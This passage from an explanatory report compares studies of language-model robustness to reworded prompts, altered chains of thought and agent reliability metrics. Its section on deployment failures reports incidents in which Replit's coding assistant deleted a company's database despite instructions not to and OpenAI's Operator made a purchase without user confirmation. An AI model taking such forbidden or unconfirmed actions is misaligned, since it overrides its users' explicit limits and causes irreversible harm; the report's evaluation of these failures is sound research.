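| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 8.5 | 16.5 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 9.3 | 7.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 9.4 | 21.6 | 11.5 |

The largest Qwen model lost the least accuracy, but the middle one lost more than the smallest, so robustness did not improve steadily with size. An eightfold increase in Qwen's size reduced the harm from word-level edits by less than a fifth. GPT-5 lost more accuracy on average than the smallest Qwen model, although it may have started with more correct answers.

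Romanou and colleagues also define a brittleness score, the share of the variation in results that comes from changes to the prompt rather than differences between questions. This score can make the more accurate of two equally steady models look more fragile. Suppose one model is 60% accurate and another is 90% accurate, and for each model, two versions of a ticket produce one right and one wrong decision 6% of the time. The variance due to the prompt is half of 6%, or 0.03, for both models. The total variance is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. Their brittleness scores are therefore 12.5% and 33%.

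The effect of size also varies between tasks. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, when the vocabulary changed, larger models tended to lose more accuracy on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss) but less on reading comprehension (−0.47). The MMLU result may partly reflect the fact that a small model close to guessing has little accuracy to lose. The same effect would make larger models look less robust on reading comprehension too, so their advantage there may be larger than it appears.

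*LANTERN* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions were more robust than their base models. It also concluded that scale alone doesn't ensure robustness, citing the poor performance of the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. But poor performance by itself is evidence of low accuracy rather than low robustness. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) used a measure based on the probability a model assigns to a text, and found no uniform robustness ranking of model families after adjusting for each model's baseline.

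### Does reasoning help?

Many newer models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested what happens when something goes wrong partway through these steps. The study tested nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using only problems that all nine had solved (600 in maths, 231 in science and 326 in logic), so every model started with the same set of right answers.

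The researchers cut off each chain at one of five points and made one of seven changes. Most of the changes altered only the latest step, for example by adding a false fact, a wrong calculation or a paragraph from Wikipedia. In the kettle example, they might insert "12 days is past the 30-day limit". The same model then continued the altered chain eight times, and it passed if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

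Most models passed on nearly all the problems. They often wrote "Wait", identified the error and returned to the original problem. The smallest model was the weakest. In one test, a different model took over after the change. The smallest model reached 67.1% when it continued the reasoning of QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model, and 65.3% when it continued its own. QwQ reached 97.1% when it continued the smallest model's reasoning. Recovery thus depended mainly on the ability of the recovering model, which supports the view that capable models are more robust.

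Having another model paraphrase the reasoning so far did the most consistent harm, even though it preserved the content. The paraphrase expressed doubt less often, and the original model continued in the same confident style. About 8% of sentences afterwards expressed doubt, compared with 15% in unaltered reasoning, and accuracy fell. Recovering from a change can also take much more reasoning. Adding a Wikipedia paragraph made the chains of reasoning 53% to 665% longer on average, depending on the model, and a test that records only the answer would miss this increase.

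Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had solved, which gave the models equal starting accuracy but limited the test to relatively easy problems. The smallest model may have solved some of these by luck and would then have failed them on a rerun even without an intervention.

Reasoning may help less when the question contains errors. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its accuracy on 100 school maths problems from 42% to 90%. Adding typos to the problems reduced this to 70%, still much higher than the 42% it scored by answering directly without typos. On three other benchmarks, step-by-step reasoning had no consistent advantage.

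### Reliability of agents

Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure the reliability of agents separately from their accuracy. They use twelve metrics in four groups:

- consistency, whether reruns produce the same result by similar steps and at similar cost
- robustness, whether the agent copes with reworded instructions, tool faults and changed data formats
- predictability, whether its stated confidence matches its success
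- safety, whether it rarely breaks rules and does little harm when it does

The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks were 165 research questions from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from tau-bench. Each model ran every task five times. It also ran five paraphrases of each task and repeated the tasks with tool faults and with changed data formats.

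If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². This is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Prompt robustness is accuracy on the paraphrases divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. It excludes safety because a good average could hide rare but severe failures.

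Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on tau-bench and almost none on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their advantage was smaller in reliability than in accuracy.

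The two trends are hard to compare because their scales differ. Many of the robustness scores were already close to 1, so the overall score had little room to rise. Accuracy and overall reliability also correlate strongly in the tracker's published table, at about 0.92 across the 15 agents. About three-quarters of that relationship comes from the predictability score, which partly measures accuracy. An agent that always claims to be 100% confident gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy.

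Prompt robustness is closer to what the shop wants to know, and its correlation with accuracy in the same table is only about 0.12. With 15 agents, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.4 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship is possible. The agent with the highest overall reliability was 74.6% accurate and kept 84% of its accuracy after paraphrasing, while another was only 50.3% accurate but kept 96%. Like the net drop in accuracy, the share of accuracy kept can hide changes that cancel out.

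Rabanser and colleagues found no systematic link between robustness and the difficulty of GAIA's tasks, and suggest that robustness may depend more on a model's design or training. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude almost the opposite. The two studies measure robustness differently, one by comparing average accuracies and the other by requiring 24 identical answers. The tasks may also matter, because a paraphrase can send an agent to different web pages, whereas a film review contains all the evidence the model needs.

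### Do the tests predict failures in use?

Rabanser and colleagues looked back at three incidents: Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. They matched each incident with metrics that might have revealed the problem beforehand. For example, a tester could have reworded the ban on deleting the database to see whether the assistant still obeyed it. They conclude that systematic testing could have identified the weaknesses behind all three incidents before release.

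This is plausible, but they chose the relevant metrics after the failures were known. The analysis also doesn't show how many agents with equally poor scores caused no trouble. To test whether robustness scores predict failures, researchers would have to score many systems before release, audit their decisions in use, and check whether robustness predicts errors better than accuracy alone does. None of the model comparisons described here did this, so they provide little evidence about how well benchmark robustness predicts failures in deployment.

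Another case described by Rabanser and colleagues shows why a robustness score can't replace an accuracy test. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, although the airline's policy ruled this out, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. If the chatbot gave the same false answer however the question was worded, it would have passed a consistency test, but checking its answer against the policy would have exposed the mistake.

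Better scores on one test may not carry over to other problems either. *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes experiments that changed models' training data, design and training procedure. Almost all of the changes improved only one metric at a time. A supplier that trains its model to handle typos may therefore do well on a typo test without improving how the model handles a missing delivery date.
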